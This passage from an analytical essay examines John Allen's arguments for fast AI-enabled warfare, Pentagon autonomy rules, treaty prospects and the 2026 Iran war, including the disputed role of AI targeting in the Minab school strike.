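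Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging the software's conclusions and stay able to work without it. All of this takes time, but mostly in training or after the event, when speed matters less.

### What the Pentagon directive requires

Allen told the Princeton audience that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was "a remarkable document in its prescience". According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, but was meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

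The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept this approach. Under the definitions DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the difference between the two depends on who judges the target.

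Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both must pass realistic tests. Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from senior officials before development and before the military fields them, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Breaking Defense notes an exemption for some operator-supervised defensive systems that fire at equipment, not people. The missile example would probably be exempt, so the Pentagon draws much the same line between missiles and people.

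The human-judgment requirement is weaker than it sounds. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. An officer could satisfy the requirement by judging when and where to release a swarm, without seeing any of the targets the swarm then attacks. Officials can also waive the senior review, the directive's most demanding safeguard, "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, the year Allen praised the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This may be because the Pentagon was not yet building weapons that needed it.

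CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

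The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. A new four-star command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define human judgment. Liang reports that its draft defence bill would require weapons that operators can supervise and stop, with manual control as a fallback and a record of how the system selected its targets. The record would help with the accountability problem that Hennessey described, because investigators could at least see what the machine had done. But the power to stop a weapon does little for an operator who has only four seconds to use it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the House version of the bill leaves far more to the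 Pentagon.

### Treaties and the decision Allen doesn't name

Allen told the Princeton audience that no country could control such weapons alone. He was open to a treaty that banned them completely or one that allowed them only for certain uses. He also wanted treaties to cover the predictive algorithms behind them, though he said "it's not binary" and that a treaty might permit an algorithm for some purposes only. He conceded that rogue states would break the rules, but he thought a coalition of democracies could put heavy pressure on them.

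A treaty limiting how autonomous weapons are used fits Allen's concerns better than a complete ban. It could allow automatic defence against missiles and forbid automatic attacks on people. But it would be hard to verify, because a software update might remove a drone's need for an operator's approval, and inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check a setting. At the 2018 forum, Hennessey said that a country persuades others to accept limits by accepting some itself. Allen's warnings about faster rivals make that politically harder for an American government.

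The UN talks have moved slowly. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was asked to draft elements for a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text, and even agreed elements would not be a treaty. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

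Governments also disagree about the standard of control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's standard is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Meaningful control seems to require at least that a person has time to think, whereas NATO's wording lets each military decide what is appropriate and might permit no human decision at all when the fighting is fast enough.

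Allen does not name a decision in any of these three cases that must stay with a person even if that slows the response. In the 2018 report, even key decisions can go to a machine. At the forum he asked where the human should be and left the question open, and at Princeton he relied on the limits of 2019 AI. He comes closest with the story of Petrov, which implies that a person should judge a warning of nuclear attack, but he offered it as a lesson in scepticism, not as a rule.

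The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This could delay a launch, and a government that fears losing its missiles to a first strike may have only minutes to launch them. Liang notes that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. A ban on automated launch decisions also does not by itself keep AI out of early warning. An officer in Petrov's position could therefore keep the right to decide but still depend on a machine for most of what he knew.

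## The 2021 case for adopting autonomous weapons early

At Princeton, Allen had been open to treaties limiting autonomous weapons. Two years later, on 16 December 2021, he and Husain argued for adopting such weapons early. They were speaking to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a US Defense Department programme, in the session that produced the loosest of their three definitions of hyperwar. The published text is the organisers' two-paragraph summary, which attributes some claims to Allen and others to no one. It is Allen's latest statement on the subject that is easy to find. He spoke ten weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and four years before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so he may have changed his mind since.

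### The argument

In the summary, Allen and Husain reason roughly as follows:

1. Rivals of the United States are already investing heavily in automated and autonomous weapons.
2. In a war, the side that lags behind in these technologies decides more slowly, is easier to surprise, adapts more slowly and aims less accurately.
3. The United States should therefore adopt them early, despite the moral dilemma they pose.

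The conclusion follows only if these disadvantages outweigh the moral dilemma. The organisers mention the dilemma but don't describe it or explain why it matters less. If the worry is that machines will kill people who are not lawful targets, a rival's willingness to accept such killings doesn't make them lawful. Allen would still have to show that the weapons could make his three judgments, and in 2019 he said they were nowhere near doing so.

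The organisers also write that history supports the second premise, but give no examples. American history offers mixed evidence at best that better technology wins wars. The United States had overwhelming firepower and a technological lead in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, where Allen commanded, and none ended as decisively as it had hoped.

Husain's own remark to the session that advanced software had already spread widely weakens the case for hurrying, because a lead in something that rivals can easily obtain may not last. A better reason to start early is that armies learn slowly. The National Defense University's introduction to the session, under Allen and Husain's names, calls for organisational change and for "safer, more explainable AI systems". Those goals support early testing and training, which a military can do for years before it lets a weapon choose whom to kill.

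### "Moral collapse"

Allen also claimed that fast American decisions would force opponents to "close their OODA loop to zero, leading to a moral collapse". In Boyd's vocabulary, "moral" may refer to will, trust and cohesion, and Allen probably didn't mean ethics. A moral collapse would then be the point at which an army stops wanting to fight, or stops fighting as one force.

The organisers describe a near-zero loop as a normal part of hyperwar, so a loop of zero probably ruins the enemy because he reaches it by skipping steps. Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to hold a bridge, then learns that the attackers blew it up an hour ago. He sends the battalion to a ford, but the attackers have already crossed it. After a few more such orders, he is reacting without looking, and his officers no longer believe him.

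This works only against a much slower opponent. A rival with fast machines of its own could also complete the whole loop in seconds, and the danger then is a flash war. Allen's promise of collapse therefore fits badly with his premise that rivals are investing heavily, because successful investment would make them less likely to collapse.

### What a rival's weapons justify

In 2018 West and Allen noted that China and Russia were less troubled by the ethical debate, and concluded that America should prepare to defend itself against their autonomous weapons. The 2021 conclusion goes further by supporting early adoption of such weapons. To defend against a drone swarm, a country needs jammers, decoys, shelters and interceptors, some of which may have to fire without approval. The need for these defences does not show that the country also needs a swarm that hunts people, just as soldiers' need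 for gas masks did not show that their own side needed poison gas.

Allen could answer that a purely defensive force lets the enemy choose when and where to attack, and that the best way to stop a swarm may be to destroy it before launch. But a drone depot doesn't move, so a person can usually take the time to approve a strike on it. Nor does retaliation have to be autonomous to deter an enemy, though it does have to be painful.

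Chinese planners could make Allen's argument about the United States. If each side treats the other's investment as a reason for its own, both end up with the weapons and neither gains much of a speed advantage.

Pressure to win does not always remove people from the decision to strike. Ukraine has strong reasons to use whatever works, but Military Times reported in March 2026 that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to left the final decision to a human operator, to limit harm to civilians.

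### Is the faster side more accurate?

Speed can improve accuracy when the target is moving. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, an army that takes an hour to decide will hit an empty field. But a quick system can also be wrong about what it sees. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Military Times, Project Maven's software identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Machine vision has improved since then.

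*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a mistake that better vision would not necessarily have prevented, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

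Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. His title mentions a rise in civilian deaths, but this doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the fighting may have changed at the same time. Still, people who claim that faster targeting is also more accurate need to provide evidence.

### The argument restated in 2026

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes a more careful case for speed. According to the article, software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An adversary who removes the person from its own cycle would be orders of magnitude faster.

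The best evidence comes from computer security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average dropped to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to less than a day in 2026. If AI can write a fix in minutes but a person needs two days to approve it, attackers may get in first.

This is a better argument for automatic defence than for autonomous weapons. Administrators can usually undo a bad repair. The author says that reversible and irreversible actions need different rules, and rejects a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions. The author also says that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but the flaw-finding AI systems named in the article come from two American companies, Anthropic and Google.

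The 2021 argument's harder challenge is to people who find a human in the loop reassuring. If the reviewer redoes the machine's analysis, there is little reason to use the machine, but approving the strike without checking the analysis slows it without making it safer. The author would narrow or slow the system until people can properly check it, or else admit that the machine decides and design the safeguards around that.

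The dilemma is only partial, because checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. An officer told that a building is a barracks can look at a recent photograph or search for the address without going through thousands of intercepted calls. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, has a different reply to arguments of this kind. Discussing the Iran war, not this article, he says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

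### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tests part of Allen's case. It is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because reports describe AI helping people choose targets, not weapons acting alone. Iran was also far weaker than the rivals Allen had in mind. But the American side had the speed advantage he recommended, and the war shows some of what that advantage achieved.

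Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how the Maven Smart System, the successor to the original project, produced that speed. Palantir's software combines radar, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. Commanders can ask for a list of a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system then suggests which unit should attack and with which weapon, and after the strike it can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. O'Connor says more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, out of the roughly 13,000 that Lacey mentions.

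Some of the speed clearly helped. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites an Air Force general who said AI had cut the time needed to send threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Pilots can avoid a missile site only if the warning reaches them in time. This is good evidence for Allen's second premise, and the example doesn't involve a machine deciding to kill.

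John Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, is much more critical of the bombing. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo for the strikes on schools and hospitals. He puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, which in theory leaves just under three minutes for each. That figure indicates the reviewers' workload but doesn't measure how long they spent on any one target, because many people can review targets at once and planners had chosen some of them long before the war.

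Arquilla writes that strategic air power, "even AI-aided, failed yet again". Bombing had often failed to make governments give in before anyone used AI, so the war doesn't show that AI made bombing less effective. But it does count against the hope that AI would finally make bombing decisive.

It also counts against Allen's idea of "moral collapse". The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day, and few governments have faced so many attacks so quickly. In July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet nearly nine months after Khamenei's death, O'Connor reports, his son was leading the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

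Cooper, by contrast, said that the United States met its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power, according to the Washington Institute. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) also calls precise strikes at little risk to American troops the Pentagon's most obvious strength, though it lists several weaknesses. Cooper's claim concerns destroying missile launchers, which is a separate achievement from the one Allen predicted, breaking a government's will.

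### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts go as high as 175. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November 2026, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed sources.

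In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts for the strike, which critics had quickly blamed on AI. The site had probably been on a target list that the military built over decades. The school stood on what had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but analysts missed the changes or never updated the database. Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, and he notes that an internet search might have prevented it.

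Later reports suggested that the error came from more than simple ignorance. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was lost because the military's systems didn't communicate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for "expediency". The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software.

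The role of AI remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), in which David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, says he believes a person made the final decision. The causes Pentagon investigators found included old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, according to Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026).

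Palantir's software could have worked as designed, as the company says, and still have contributed. A program that ranks targets from an outdated database will pass on the database's mistakes faster than a team of analysts would. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies current practice can speed up that type of error. The error can also happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people.

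The strike on the school in Minab shows a weakness in the claim that the slower side aims less accurately. The faster side is supposed to win because it acts on more recent information, but in Minab a fast targeting process used information that was about ten years old, and deciding faster did not update it. The school was also in a fixed location, so checking it in the days before the war would have put the attackers at almost no disadvantage.

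Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is also early adoption of AI, but its purpose is to catch mistakes before a strike. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Companies may now see a market for such tools, since by November TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing Palantir's focus on civilian protection.
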